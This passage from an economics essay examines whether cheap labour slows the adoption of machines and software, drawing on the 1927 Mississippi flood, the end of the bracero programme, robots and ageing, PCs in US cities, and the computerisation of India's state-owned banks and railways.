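Invoices also suit a mixture because code alone reads them badly. Trooskens and colleagues tested 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned and in different layouts. Code that looked for fixed patterns extracted only 20.3 per cent of the key fields, such as the date and total, correctly. A model that read each invoice got 80 per cent. A program that used the model only to read the fields and code for the rest also got 80 per cent, and did better on the individual lines. The furniture maker could use a model to read the varnish bill and a program to match it, then pass the dispute over the leaking drums to an agent or a clerk. But with one field in five wrong, the firm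 would need further checks before it paid a bill. The tests used a model from late 2025, and newer ones probably read invoices better.

### How much to automate, and who shares the cost

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a firm divides work between people and AI by choosing the level of AI accuracy that minimises the combined cost of the AI system and the remaining labour. The paper measures the saving in labour by how much uncertainty the AI removes. If a worker has to identify one fault out of ten equally likely ones, an AI that reliably narrows the list to two does about 70 per cent of the work.

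For a simple two-way classification, a small system replaces an estimated 80 per cent of the labour. A system with four times the data, a model 20 times larger and five times as many training steps replaces an estimated 91 per cent. The computing needed for training is proportional to model size times steps, so the larger system needs about 100 times as much to replace another 11 per cent of the labour.

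The researchers applied this to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, such as inspecting luggage scans. If each firm had to develop its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8 per cent of the pay for this work, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one supplier could develop each system for the whole economy, the total would rise to 99.6 per cent, with 95.8 points from full automation.

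The gap follows from the break-even formula, because a shared system spreads F over far more cases. It also weakens the study's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. That conclusion holds when firms build alone, but in the study's figures partial automation almost disappears when they share a system. The firm-level estimate may also be out of date, since it uses a survey from late 2023 and includes the cost of an engineering team that AI can now partly replace.

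Buying from a software vendor is one way to share F. The furniture maker pays a small part of the cost of an accounting system that thousands of firms use. As F falls, sharing it saves less, and the firm has more reason to build its own software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) treats human oversight as part of the cost of building, not a reason to rule it out. Shared software keeps its advantage where upkeep is expensive, as when a program has to keep up with employment law.

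### Results that labour cannot produce

Sometimes only software can produce the result a firm needs, whereas the comparisons so far assume that labour could produce it too, at a different cost. Suppose the furniture maker has one oak cabinet left, and two customers order it on the website in the same second. A database accepts one order and refuses the other. Clerks could sort out a double sale the next day, but no number of them could prevent it. AI agents work faster, but two agents serving the two customers would still need a single record that only one of them could change at a time. Labour can't replace the software at any wage, so the firm has to decide whether never selling the same cabinet twice is worth F.

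## Whether low wages slow the adoption of machines and software

Rich countries have higher wages and more machines, but this alone does not show that low wages slow automation. Machines make workers more productive, so they may be causing the high wages. Rich countries also have bigger firms, better schools and steadier electricity. To isolate the effect of cheap labour, economists look for events that changed the supply of low-paid workers in some places and not in others, for reasons unrelated to machinery. Employers who lose such workers should then buy more machines than employers who keep them, because higher wages lower the volume of work at which a machine breaks even.

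### Cotton and tomatoes

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters there grew cotton with low-paid black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. The Red Cross housed many of the displaced workers in camps that local planters in effect controlled. Guards in some camps forced black refugees to work and beat those who tried to leave. Many families moved to Chicago and other northern cities and did not come back.

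Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the 1927 flood. Between 1920 and 1930 the black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and most of that gap lasted. By 1940 the value of farm machinery in a fully flooded county had risen by 46 to 81 per cent relative to an unflooded one, depending on how many geographical differences the estimate controlled for. Tractors were still rare, and the estimated gain was about one extra tractor for every 25 farms.

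The gap between the flooded counties and the others was small in 1930 and grew for decades. This does not fit the rival explanation that the flood destroyed old equipment and planters replaced it with better models, because the flooded counties would then have jumped ahead at once and the others would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Counties beside other southern rivers, which had not flooded, also showed no comparable change. A more serious weakness is that Hornbeck and Naidu had no county figures for wages, so they infer from the departures that labour became more expensive. White workers also moved in, and the total population hardly changed. The planters lost a group of workers whom they could pay very little and hinder from leaving, so the result is about the price and terms of labour more than the number of workers.

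Cheap labour had been the profitable choice for the planters. They tried hard to get their workers back after the flood, and land prices did not jump, as they might have if mechanised farming had been a more profitable method that everyone had overlooked.

Mechanisation was also slow because of how planters hired. Tractors could prepare and cultivate a cotton field well before the 1930s, but the harvest still needed many workers. Planters therefore kept workers on annual contracts to be sure of having them at harvest, and a tractor in spring saved the labour of people they were paying anyway. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whom Hornbeck and Naidu quote, argued that "the form of that cheap labor", as well as its cheapness, made machines less profitable. Likewise, if the furniture maker needs a clerk on a monthly wage to chase suppliers about mismatched bills, a program that does the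 matching saves no wages until the firm can manage with one clerk fewer.

In the 1960s the American government deliberately cut the supply of cheap farm labour. Under agreements with Mexico, almost half a million seasonal workers, known as braceros, came to American farms each year. President Kennedy believed that they held down the pay of American farm workers, and the Johnson administration ended the scheme on 31 December 1964. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses state records from government archives to compare the states that had relied on braceros with those that had not. The most dependent states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, according to an earlier version of the paper.

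Farm wages in states of this kind rose no faster than in other states, and American workers did not gain jobs. On standard estimates, wages in a typical one should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had gone on working as before. The rise should have been about 3 per cent if they had only bought more of the kinds of equipment they already had.

Farmers changed their methods instead. A machine that roughly doubled what each worker could harvest had been available to tomato growers since the late 1950s, but few had bought it. California's tomato growers, who had relied on braceros more than anyone, adopted it almost immediately once the braceros were gone. Ohio's growers, who had lost no workers, did not switch. No comparable machine existed for crops such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries. Clemens and colleagues tracked six crops that growers could not readily mechanise, and output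 of five fell sharply and stayed low.

As long as some farms pick by hand and others by machine, the wage settles where the two methods are about equally profitable. If workers leave, more farms switch to machines and the wage stays where it was. This is why wages stayed flat even though farms lost a third of their workforce, and why wages alone don't show the effect of that loss.

Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on machines suggestive, since it covers only a handful of crops. They also checked the obvious alternative explanations. Members of Congress from the states that depended on braceros supported the scheme to the end, which suggests that farm lobbies did not let it lapse because the machines were ready. More than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years, which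 suggests that growers did not hire the same men illegally. The timing is a little blurred, because the Kennedy administration had already begun in 1962 to raise the wage that farmers had to pay braceros.

Tomato growers could react to the labour shortage within a season or two because engineers had already built a harvester. Lettuce growers faced the same shortage without such a machine, so they could only grow less.

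### Factories and robots

Immigration can also supply cheap labour. Immigrants to the United States in the 1980s and 1990s tended to settle where earlier immigrants lived, so the supply of less-skilled workers grew much faster in some cities than in others. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) found that plants making equipment and fabricated metal goods adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output in cities where that supply grew faster. The machines replaced the least-skilled workers and raised demand for workers with mid-level skills.

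Plants in both kinds of city had similar plans for automation at the start, so the difference probably came from the new workers rather than from earlier differences between the cities. Lewis, in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, had already found the same pattern in government surveys of manufacturers from 1988 and 1993, even among plants in the same narrow industry. Immigrants may choose cities partly for their jobs, which could distort the comparison. They also tend to settle where earlier immigrants live, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The result covers only a few industries in one rich country.

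Ageing has the opposite effect to immigration because it shrinks the age group that does most manual factory work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, counted industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. Where this ratio rose by ten percentage points more than elsewhere, firms installed 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three. Germany was ageing faster than the United States by roughly 20 points, which accounts for half of its lead in adopting robots. Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption.

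Automation might itself change a country's age structure, for instance if young people emigrate when factories stop hiring. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which industrial robots are unlikely to have influenced, and got nearly the same estimate. The result is less secure among the 31 countries in the sample that belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because birth rates predict ageing less well there. A country with low birth rates might also have some other trait that favours robots. But the estimates were mostly similar when Acemoglu and Restrepo compared two periods within the same country, which removes the effect of any permanent trait. They infer from the scarcity of workers that higher wages lead firms to adopt robots, and did not observe this directly. They also found more robots in countries whose labour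 laws and unions probably raise the cost of employing people.

Firms in ageing countries also invent more of this machinery and sell it abroad. More than 80 per cent of the 381,000 robots that firms installed in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. A factory in a young, low-wage country can buy a machine that nobody there had much reason to invent, and the price falls as makers sell more. This suggests that low wages delay automation more than they prevent it.

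These studies have different weak points. For example, flood damage cannot explain the adoption of the tomato harvester, and farm lobbying cannot explain Germany's use of robots. Separate errors are unlikely to have all produced the same result, so cheap labour probably does slow the adoption of machines. Other factors matter too, since ageing explains only half of the gap in robot use between Germany and the United States.

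Cheap labour can speed up the adoption of machines that need it, even though it slows the adoption of machines that do its work. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, used immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate which workers went best with factory capital. Before about 1890, capital raised the value of illiterate workers more than that of literate ones, so a large supply of unskilled labour in a county gave factory owners a reason to invest. Later, capital went increasingly well with skilled workers.

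### Computers and cheap graduates

That distinction matters for software, which does some people's work and needs other people to run it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries imported more robots, but they found no relationship between ageing and computer imports. They note that computers often help workers with their existing tasks and replace people in fewer of them. But a shortage of factory workers would not give firms much reason to computerise an accounts office, so the result is weak evidence about how cheap clerks affect the adoption of software.

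Better evidence comes from the spread of the personal computer across American cities. *Labor Supply and Personal Computer Adoption* (Doms and Lewis, 2006) used a survey of about 80,000 workplaces a year from 1990 to 2002. Even among workplaces of the same size in the same industry, PC use differed greatly between cities. In 1990 a typical workplace in the San Francisco area had 15.8 more PCs per hundred employees than one in Hickory, North Carolina, a furniture-making town. By 2000 the gap was 27.9. The share of workers with a college degree explained half of the variation between cities, and accounting for the number of engineers and programmers or the presence of a local software industry hardly changed this.

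Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?*, model firms as choosing between an old way of working and a new one that uses PCs and a higher proportion of graduates. Where graduates are plentiful, they cost less relative to other workers, so the new method becomes profitable sooner. Data from 217 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000 fit the model well. Firms adopted PCs most heavily where graduates had been abundant and relatively cheap, and graduates' pay advantage then grew most in those places, as the new method raised demand for them.

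PCs might instead have drawn graduates to the cities that used them. To test this, Beaudry and colleagues predicted each city's supply of graduates from its college share in 1940 and its school enrolment in 1880, long before PCs existed. Cities with a larger predicted supply still adopted more PCs. The researchers could not completely rule out another explanation, that easier trade and movement between cities evened out pay, but the actual movement of people and industries gave it little support.

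So computers spread faster where the workers who used them were relatively cheap. The same finding implies that they spread more slowly where less-educated workers were relatively cheap. Most poor countries have few graduates for their size, which makes graduates expensive compared with clerks. On this model, firms there would be slow to computerise even if none of them compared the price of a program with a clerk's wage. The evidence is limited because wages differ far less between San Francisco and Hickory than between San Francisco and Mumbai. PC counts also don't show what software people ran, and an accounting system and a word processor do very different things for a firm.

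In the model, the effect of local wages is temporary. If PCs are expensive enough, nobody adopts them. As they get cheaper, firms in cities with many graduates adopt them first. Once they are cheap enough, every firm adopts them, whatever the local wage. AI coding tools may be moving business software through this last stage by making it cheaper to write.

Whether cheap AI labour slows the adoption of software depends on which job the AI does. An agent that matches invoices itself competes with invoice-matching software, as workers who picked tomatoes by hand competed with the mechanical harvester. An agent that writes, runs and repairs programs is more like a graduate working on a PC, and the evidence from American cities suggests that firms would use more software if such work were cheap.

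### An experiment in Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai, where labour stayed cheap throughout the study. The researchers gave a random group of plants several months of free advice from consultants, and gave the control plants only a short diagnosis. The consultants taught managers to record machine breakdowns, defects and yarn stocks every day, and to act on the figures. Productivity in the advised plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, less waste and smaller stocks.

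An earlier version of the study also found that the advised plants used computers more, because the new routines required managers to collect and analyse data. Wages cannot explain this, since both groups of plants hired from the same labour market. Before the advice, a mill that did not record its defects had no defect data to enter into a computer, whatever it paid its clerks.

The firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or did not believe they would work. Low computer use in a low-wage country may therefore reflect how managers run their firms, which higher wages would not necessarily change. The experiment covered few plants and did not vary wages, so it cannot show that wages have no effect. It does show that employers with cheap labour may want more computing once they organise work around records, which supports the view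 that software does more for a firm than save labour.

### Poorer countries

The World Bank has surveyed thousands of firms about the methods they use for particular jobs. In accounting, these range from handwritten books through spreadsheets to software that links the whole firm. In *Bridging the Technological Divide*, Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin and Marcio Cruz (2022) report that most firms in developing countries are far from using the most advanced methods, though larger firms are closer. They also found that a single firm often uses an advanced method for one function and a basic one for another. The general level of wages cannot explain these differences within a firm, so other factors must also affect what it computerises. These probably include the volume of work, customers' demands and what the owner knows.

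*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates how much work would be worth automating in 124 economies. It uses a language model to assess 18,797 tasks separately for each country, taking account of local conditions as well as the technology. The share of tasks open to automation ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of the assessments rated a task as "exposed" under assumed American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 per cent in high-income countries.

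Low wages may help explain that gap, but China ranks at the top with wages still well below American ones, which suggests that wages are far from decisive. The researchers' analysis of the reasons the model gave found that machinery, digital records and connected systems made automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships made it less so. If a firm keeps its files on paper, software can't easily replace a clerk there, whatever the clerk's wage, because it has no digital records to process.

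Firms also seem to adopt software before robots. Rule-based workflows, which include most of what accounting software does, make up more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries, against about a quarter in high-income ones. Physical machinery accounts for about 5 per cent of automatable tasks in low-income countries and 25 per cent in high-income ones. Clerical jobs are exposed to automation even in the poorest economies. However, only a small share of tasks in poor countries can be automated. If a poor country could automate 10 per cent of its tasks and half of those were rule-based, the rule-based ones would make up 5 per cent of all its tasks.

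The main weakness is that a language model supplied the judgements, and it may have been trained on very little material about work in South Sudan. Garg and colleagues tested the scores against the World Bank's survey. In 11 of 12 countries, country-specific scores were better than fixed scores at predicting how sophisticated firms' technology was, and their errors were about 13 per cent smaller overall. This makes the broad pattern believable but does not show what causes it. The scores also measure what would be feasible, not what firms have bought.

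### What software spending in China and India can show

People often say that Chinese and Indian firms hire staff for work that American firms give to software. This is plausible. Suppose a program costs $100 a month per user and saves a clerk a tenth of the working month. That time is worth $400 if the clerk earns $4,000 a month, but only $40 if the clerk earns $400. If the program's price and the time it saves are the same for both firms, the firm paying the lower wage should keep hiring, and some Chinese and Indian firms surely do.

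But low spending on software is poor evidence of how many firms do this. A vendor can copy a program for almost nothing, so it can sell the same product for $30 in a low-wage country and still profit, which a tractor maker cannot do. Spending in India would then be far lower even if every Indian clerk used the program.

Piracy has the same effect, because the copies are free. The Software Alliance, a trade group for software makers, estimated that in 2017 unlicensed copies made up 66 per cent of the software on personal computers in China and 56 per cent in India, against 15 per cent in the United States. The group campaigns against piracy and has an interest in high figures, but the difference between the countries is too large to dismiss, so firms in China and India used far more software than they paid for. The figures are old, however, and cover programs on personal computers. Vendors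 have since moved much business software online, where it is harder to copy.

The spending figures also leave out software that companies write themselves. When a company's own programmers write its stock-control program, the cost appears in its accounts as wages. Low wages make this more attractive, so a low-wage country could use a lot of software but have a small software market. In that case, low wages would reduce software companies' sales without slowing the adoption of software.

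Firm size is probably the hardest cause to separate from wages, because poor countries have many small workshops. At 500 bills a year, even a firm whose clerks cost $4 per bill would need about 30 years to recover the $60,000 cost of its own invoice program. Small workshops would therefore buy little business software even at American wages, and raising wages would not turn them into large firms.

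Low wages probably explain part of the low spending in both countries, but none of these studies separates their effect from the effects of discounts, piracy, home-made systems and small firms. Large employers that had to pay for their systems and had plenty of cheap clerks, such as India's railways and state-owned banks, provide a better test.

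## Why India computerised its banks and railways when clerks were cheap

India's state-owned banks hired hundreds of thousands of people in the 1970s and still fell behind with their accounts. In July 1969 the government had nationalised 14 large commercial banks, told them to open branches in places that had none, and set targets for lending to farmers, small businesses and the poor. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, described what followed in its *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984). Its deputy governor, C. Rangarajan, chaired the committee.

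Banks employed 220,000 people at the end of 1969 and 594,000 at the end of 1980. Their branches increased from about 9,000 in 1969 to about 45,700 by 1983. The work grew faster than the staff, since loan accounts, most of them small, rose from about one million in 1968 to 20 million in 1980. Recruits were easy to find. One member told the Lok Sabha (1990), the lower house of parliament, that thousands applied for a single post.

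Even so, more than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books, that is, checking that the debits, credits and ledger entries agreed. Branches could not properly complete the returns that the government and the Reserve Bank required until they had done this. Final figures for the weekly return that showed whether banks were obeying the law came four to six months late. Figures for loans to failing companies took eight to ten months, and a year after the deadline only half the returns on lending in each district had arrived. A committee of the Indian Banks' Association, which represents the banks' managements, concluded that computers were the only solution.

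The government had caused some of the trouble. A branch had to submit more than 100 kinds of return, or about 1,300 forms a year, and many required the same information in slightly different formats. Asking for less information would have helped, much as Ford saved work by abolishing invoices. But every bank has to balance its books, and the branches were failing at that too.

### Why more clerks did not help

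Bank staff had to record every cash deposit several times. The cashier wrote it in a list and stamped a receipt. The accounts department wrote it in a second list, as a check on the cashier. A ledger-keeper added it to the customer's account, and the balancing section entered it in the day's record of transactions. The day's debits and credits then had to agree with each other and with the two lists before anyone could update the general ledger, the branch's summary of all its accounts.

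Large branches often handled more than 1,000 vouchers (the slips that record each transaction) a day, and some handled up to 5,000. If clerks copied 1,000 vouchers four times each and got one copy in every 1,000 wrong, they would make about four mistakes a day, and the chance of a day without any would be under 2 per cent (0.999^4,000). To find a mistake or a missing voucher, somebody had to compare the lists entry by entry while the next day's vouchers piled up.

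Most major branches were several weeks behind in balancing their ledgers. Some left certain ledgers unbalanced for years, and some hired outside agencies because their own staff could not trace the discrepancies. Clerks' mistakes in calculating interest cost the big banks considerable money. Fraudsters also took advantage of the backlog, because false entries went unnoticed in unbalanced ledgers.

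Extra clerks could copy faster, but they also created more records to reconcile. Large branches already split the day's record among several people, each with a separate book called a supplementary, and somebody then had to carry the totals into the main book. The furniture maker's 1,000 free clerks, each with their own notes, would have had the same problem.

More staff might have helped with the statistical returns. Each loan had 12 to 15 characteristics, such as the type of borrower and the security, and clerks re-sorted the same accounts for each return. Several people can easily share sorting. But the returns also needed balances from the ledgers, and the branches gave this work the lowest priority.

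Using computers for just one step had not solved the problem either. The State Bank of India, the largest bank, used a computer to match records of money sent between branches with records of its arrival. The matching ran six months to two years late because clerks still prepared the records by hand and investigated mismatches afterwards. The committee concluded that a machine had to record each transaction where it took place.

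It therefore proposed ledger machines for the branches, each with a keyboard, a screen, a printer and two floppy-disk drives. The clerk would type in each voucher once, and the machine would update the account, list the day's transactions, calculate interest and refuse any cheque the customer had stopped. A clerk would still check the printed list against the vouchers. The software would replace the copying and adding up, but a person would still work at the counter.

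The committee expected the machines to reduce the workload by no more than 10 per cent. In 1981 an industrial tribunal had allowed the Reserve Bank to use computers on condition that they displaced no more than 10 per cent of its staff. That limit may have influenced the forecast, since it would have been hard to get the unions to accept a higher forecast. The committee included bank executives, officials and academics, but nobody from a union.

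### What the unions accepted

Banks and unions agreed to the use of some accounting machines in 1966, but the unions resisted them and the banks installed few. In September 1983 the Indian Banks' Association and the All India Bank Employees' Association reached a broader agreement. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989), by a second committee under Rangarajan, sets out the agreement's terms.

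Banks could not dismiss anyone because of a machine, and they had to give clerks whose work disappeared other work in the same town. They could install ledger machines in city branches and use small computers for listed jobs such as payroll and foreign exchange. In villages and small towns, only branches with more than 15 clerks could use the machines for customers' accounts, which excluded most rural branches. No bank could have a computer more powerful than the Reserve Bank's own.

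Both sides then argued about what some of these terms meant, and in March 1987 they signed a more detailed agreement. It barred the new machines from rural and small-town branches. Elsewhere, a branch could install them only if it handled an average of at least 1,000 vouchers a day, or 750 if it belonged to a smaller bank. Each machine could have no more than 256 kilobytes of memory, could not be networked, and could do only one job, such as savings accounts. The agreement allowed up to 5,700 machines by September 1989, whereas the first committee had planned for 30,000.

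The ban on connecting machines removed much of their value. A savings-account machine without a link to the general ledger machine reduced copying at its own counter, but staff still had to transfer its totals to the ledger. The ban protected clerks' work by preserving the handovers between them.

The banks kept every clerk and paid each operator an extra 350 rupees a month, so the labour saving in the break-even formula was negative for existing staff. Computers could still reduce future hiring, since deposits and lending were growing by about 17 per cent a year. But the second committee listed better customer service, orderly books and better decisions as aims alongside productivity and profit. Like the textile mills near Mumbai that received advice, the banks wanted computers partly to improve their records.

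The number of transactions still determined which branches got computers. The first committee thought computers could be uneconomic in small branches, and the second recommended computerising all the work in branches with more than 750 vouchers a day. These were only 6 or 7 per cent of branches, but according to Rangarajan's *Growth of Computerisation in the Banking Industry* (1993), they handled 51 per cent of India's banking transactions.

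By the end of September 1989 the banks had installed 4,776 ledger machines and were using 3,409 of them for live work, about a ninth of the number first planned. The unions were only partly responsible for the shortfall. City branches also had no room, power cuts were frequent in some places, and each bank wanted its own version of the software.

Cheque clearing progressed faster, after the tribunal had allowed the Reserve Bank to computerise it. By 1989 sorting machines in Bombay, Delhi, Madras and Calcutta were handling about a million cheques and other payment slips a day. Cheques sent between those cities cleared in about a week, down from as long as four weeks. The number of cheques in the big cities was growing by 12 per cent a year, so clearing them by hand would have meant doubling the staff every six years.

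Politicians were as cautious as the unions. In the 1990 debate, Madhu Dandavate, the finance minister, said that the banks would start with about 500 of their 39,000 branches and dismiss nobody. He warned that without a balance between computers and people, "computer will survive and man will disappear". One member complained that 500 branches was too few. Others asked about new recruitment, and Dandavate promised that the overall potential for employment would not suffer.

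Three years later Rangarajan, by then governor of the Reserve Bank, was still arguing against the principle that clerks should keep any work they could do by hand, which he said "can lead to the most absurd situations". By March 1993 banks had put 6,249 ledger machines in 2,303 branches, but had begun to fully computerise only 28. That November, in *Technology and the Financial Sector*, Rangarajan (1993) told the Computer Society of India that a new agreement with the unions was opening "a phase of rapid computerisation".

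Plentiful labour slowed the banks' adoption of software, mainly through bargaining and politics. Managers had decided to buy software long before the unions would let them. Each post drew thousands of applicants, so a clerk who lost a bank job could not expect to find another as good, and the unions had strong reasons to resist.

### What happened to the clerks

The promises about jobs held for several years. The table uses successive editions of the Reserve Bank of India's *Bank Group-wise Distribution of Employees of Scheduled Commercial Banks*, including those of 2016 and 2025. Scheduled commercial banks include private, foreign and regional rural banks as well as the state-owned ones.

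| End of March | Clerks, state-owned banks | Officers, state-owned banks | Clerks, all banks | Officers, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 440,786 | 217,854 | 499,506 | 262,282 |
| 2000 | 435,354 | 233,058 | 494,081 | 291,389 |
| 2008 | 286,977 | 230,181 | 333,414 | 334,884 |
| 2013 | 398,801 | 334,061 | 484,975 | 551,712 |
| 2025 | 246,525 | 414,564 | 358,606 | 1,440,759 |

The number of clerks hardly changed in the 1990s, while the banks were adding machines. It fell by a third at the state-owned banks between 2000 and 2008, starting when the banks paid people to leave. In 2000–01, 26 of the 27 state-owned banks offered voluntary retirement, and 126,714 of their 863,188 staff applied, according to the Government of India. Business Standard's *Downsizing* reports that 99,452 people left, at a cost of 103 billion rupees, or about a million rupees each.

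The banks' wage bill fell by 21 billion rupees, or 10.1 per cent, the following year (Business Standard, *Vrs Helps Banks Save Rs 2105 Crore In Wages*). At that rate the scheme would have paid for itself in about five years. The government told the Lok Sabha (2001) that it knew of no branches closing as a result.

The banks also lost know-how through the departures. The State Bank put up a notice in a Mumbai branch asking customers to be patient, and its auditors arrived a month after several thousand staff had left. Business Standard reported that the people who could have reconciled the figures were gone. Even after 15 years of using machines, the bank still relied on its clerks for some knowledge of its accounts that was not recorded anywhere.

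The number of clerks at the state-owned banks fell by about 148,000 between 2000 and 2008, more than the total number of people who left under the scheme. The banks must therefore also have left posts empty when clerks retired, resigned or were promoted. In the same years, the banks moved their accounts from separate branch machines to core banking systems, central databases that a bank's branches share. A customer could then use any branch, and one entry could update both the customer's balance and the bank's books. The 1987 agreement had kept this kind of shared record out of the branches.

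The staff figures cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the retirement scheme. They also complicate the claim that software replaced the clerks, because the number of clerks at state-owned banks rose again by 39 per cent between 2008 and 2013, when core banking was already widespread, before falling 38 per cent by 2025. From 1992 to 2025, the state-owned banks lost 44 per cent of their clerks and nearly doubled their number of officers. Employment at all the banks in the table rose from 976,931 to 1,900,697 over the same period.

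Software probably replaced many clerks, but slowly and mostly without dismissals. Dandavate was right about existing staff, but the members who had asked about new recruits had identified the real risk, at least for people hoping to become clerks at state-owned banks.

### One record of every seat

The railways had a narrower problem than the banks. A train has a fixed number of berths, and clerks must not sell the same one twice. Clerks used to record reservations by hand in registers. Hiring more of them does not solve the problem, because a register can be in only one place and a clerk at another counter cannot see which berths are free. A railway can divide a train's berths between several registers, but then one counter may turn passengers away while another still has berths to sell, and more clerks would not fix that either.

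The railways had bought computers earlier, even though clerks were cheap. *Impact of Computerisation in Indian Railways* (Ramani, 1991) dates their first IBM machines to the late 1960s and lists revenue accounts, stock control and operating statistics among their uses. The railways spent about 2.4 billion rupees on computers between 1985 and 1990.

The reservation system began as a pilot in New Delhi on 15 November 1985 and opened at the city's main station in February 1986. *Review of Reservation Staff Working at Reservation Offices Under CCM/PS* (Kumar and Yadav, 2018), a staffing study for Northern Railway, lists its purposes as selling a place on any train from any counter, printing passenger lists and accounting for the money. In *Budget Speech 1986-87*, given that February, the transport minister, Lal (1986), said that the system already handled second-class reservations on 30 trains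 and that he hoped to have almost all trains starting from New Delhi on the computer by March.

Lal also described a planned computer system for freight, which was estimated to cost 5.2 billion rupees and expected to let each wagon carry more. Low wages don't weaken the case for such a system, because the savings would come from wagons rather than clerks.

The railways developed the reservation software with the Computer Maintenance Corporation, a state-owned company. A later railway minister, Madhavrao Scindia, called it "a wholly indigenous effort" in a speech that Debroy quotes in *The story behind PNR 610040*. India's low wages probably made the software cheaper to write.

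A shared record is of little use to a counter that has no connection to it. Debroy writes that Scindia decided in 1987 to inaugurate Calcutta's system at Howrah station, which had no data link to the reservation office. The proper antennas had not arrived, so an engineer bought an aluminium mixing bowl in the market for less than ten rupees and used it as a dish, which worked well enough to print the minister's ticket.

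The early systems in different cities ran separately. In September 1994 the railways introduced new software that became a single national system, and a clerk at any connected counter could then book a journey between any two stations on the network. One database now decided who got each berth, even when two clerks requested the last one at the same moment. The railways still needed clerks to talk to passengers, take their money and type in the bookings. In 1990, when the systems were still separate, Dandavate, a former railway minister, told parliament that the computers had curbed corruption and that nobody had lost a job because of them.

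Computerisation threatened the counter clerks only later, when passengers gained direct access to the record. The railways started selling reserved tickets on the internet in 2002. The Press Information Bureau's *From Queues to Clicks* (2026), a government account of the system, counts 650.8 million reserved tickets between June 2025 and June 2026, of which passengers booked 89 per cent online. In August 2026 the railways began moving trains from a system that can sell 32,000 tickets a minute to one that can sell more than 150,000.

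Kumar and Yadav recorded a 47 per cent fall in the number of reservation slips that staff at the New Delhi station office handled each day, from 3,318 in 2014–15 to 1,771 between April 2017 and February 2018. By then passengers were buying about 65 per cent of reserved tickets over the internet or by phone.

The Delhi offices had 637 reservation posts but only 300 people in them, as the railways had stopped filling the rest well before anyone formally proposed to abolish them. Kumar and Yadav recommended abolishing 388 posts, which would have left 249, so about 50 people would have had to move to other work. They estimated the saving at 354 million rupees a year, but most of this was the cost of vacant posts, so the saving in wages would have been much smaller.

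### Why state employers are an imperfect test

Both cases involve state bodies. Government demands for figures created much of the banks' paperwork, and unions and ministers influenced how many machines the banks could buy. A private owner could have compared the price of a program with a clerk's wage more freely, and might have bought earlier, later or not at all. The people who wrote the banking reports wanted computers, and a count of machines does not show whether branches balanced their books sooner. Faster cheque clearing is better evidence because it is a result of using the machines.

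The bank and railway cases best show what low-wage clerks could not do. Banks that had nearly trebled their staff still could not trace their errors, and no number of clerks with separate paper registers could offer every free berth at every counter. Many private firms also need shared records in which errors can be traced, though a small workshop never handles as many transactions as the banks or railways did.

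Staff figures suggest that private owners moved away from employing clerks even though they had the same abundance of applicants as the state-owned banks. Foreign banks in India had 6,277 clerks among 13,081 staff in 1992, but only 491 among 18,227 in 2008. At Indian private banks, the share of clerks fell from 56 per cent of staff in 1992 to 4 per cent in 2025, when it was still 33 per cent at state-owned banks.

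The comparison exaggerates the difference, because banks may use the word "officer" differently, and a private bank that starts with modern software has no clerks to dismiss. In the 1990 debate, Subhashini Ali also objected that foreign banks did not have the social duties of state-owned banks, which had to run thousands of village branches. The private banks still needed many workers, employing 838,441 people in 2025, more than the state-owned banks did. Nearly all of them were officers.

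## Offshoring and the demand for software since the 1990s

India's banks and railways had cheap clerks from the start. American and European firms could hire such clerks in large numbers only from the 1990s, when they began sending office work and programming abroad, mainly to India. These firms already used a lot of software, so their later spending on it helps to test whether cheap labour reduces demand for software.

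Indian labour was very cheap. Dossani and Kenney (2003), in *Lift and Shift*, interviewed executives at 46 firms that handled office work in India for foreign customers. They cite NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade group, which put the direct cost of a worker at $10,354 a year in India and $55,598 in the United States. Employment in this work rose from 106,500 to 171,500 in the year to March 2003. General Electric, one of the pioneers, had more than 12,000 such staff in India and was reportedly saving $340 million a year.

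By the break-even formula, these costs weaken the case for software. A $278,000 program pays for itself in a year if it does the work of five Americans, but in India it would have to do the work of 27 people.

### What American firms spent on software

American firms kept buying software anyway. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series, which includes programs that firms write for themselves, software investment rose from $45.4 billion in 1990 to $693.0 billion in 2024, about 15 times as much. Software prices in the bureau's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* roughly halved over the same years, so the annual volume of software investment grew about thirtyfold. Since the series began in 1959, annual spending has fallen only once, in 2002, after the dot-com crash.

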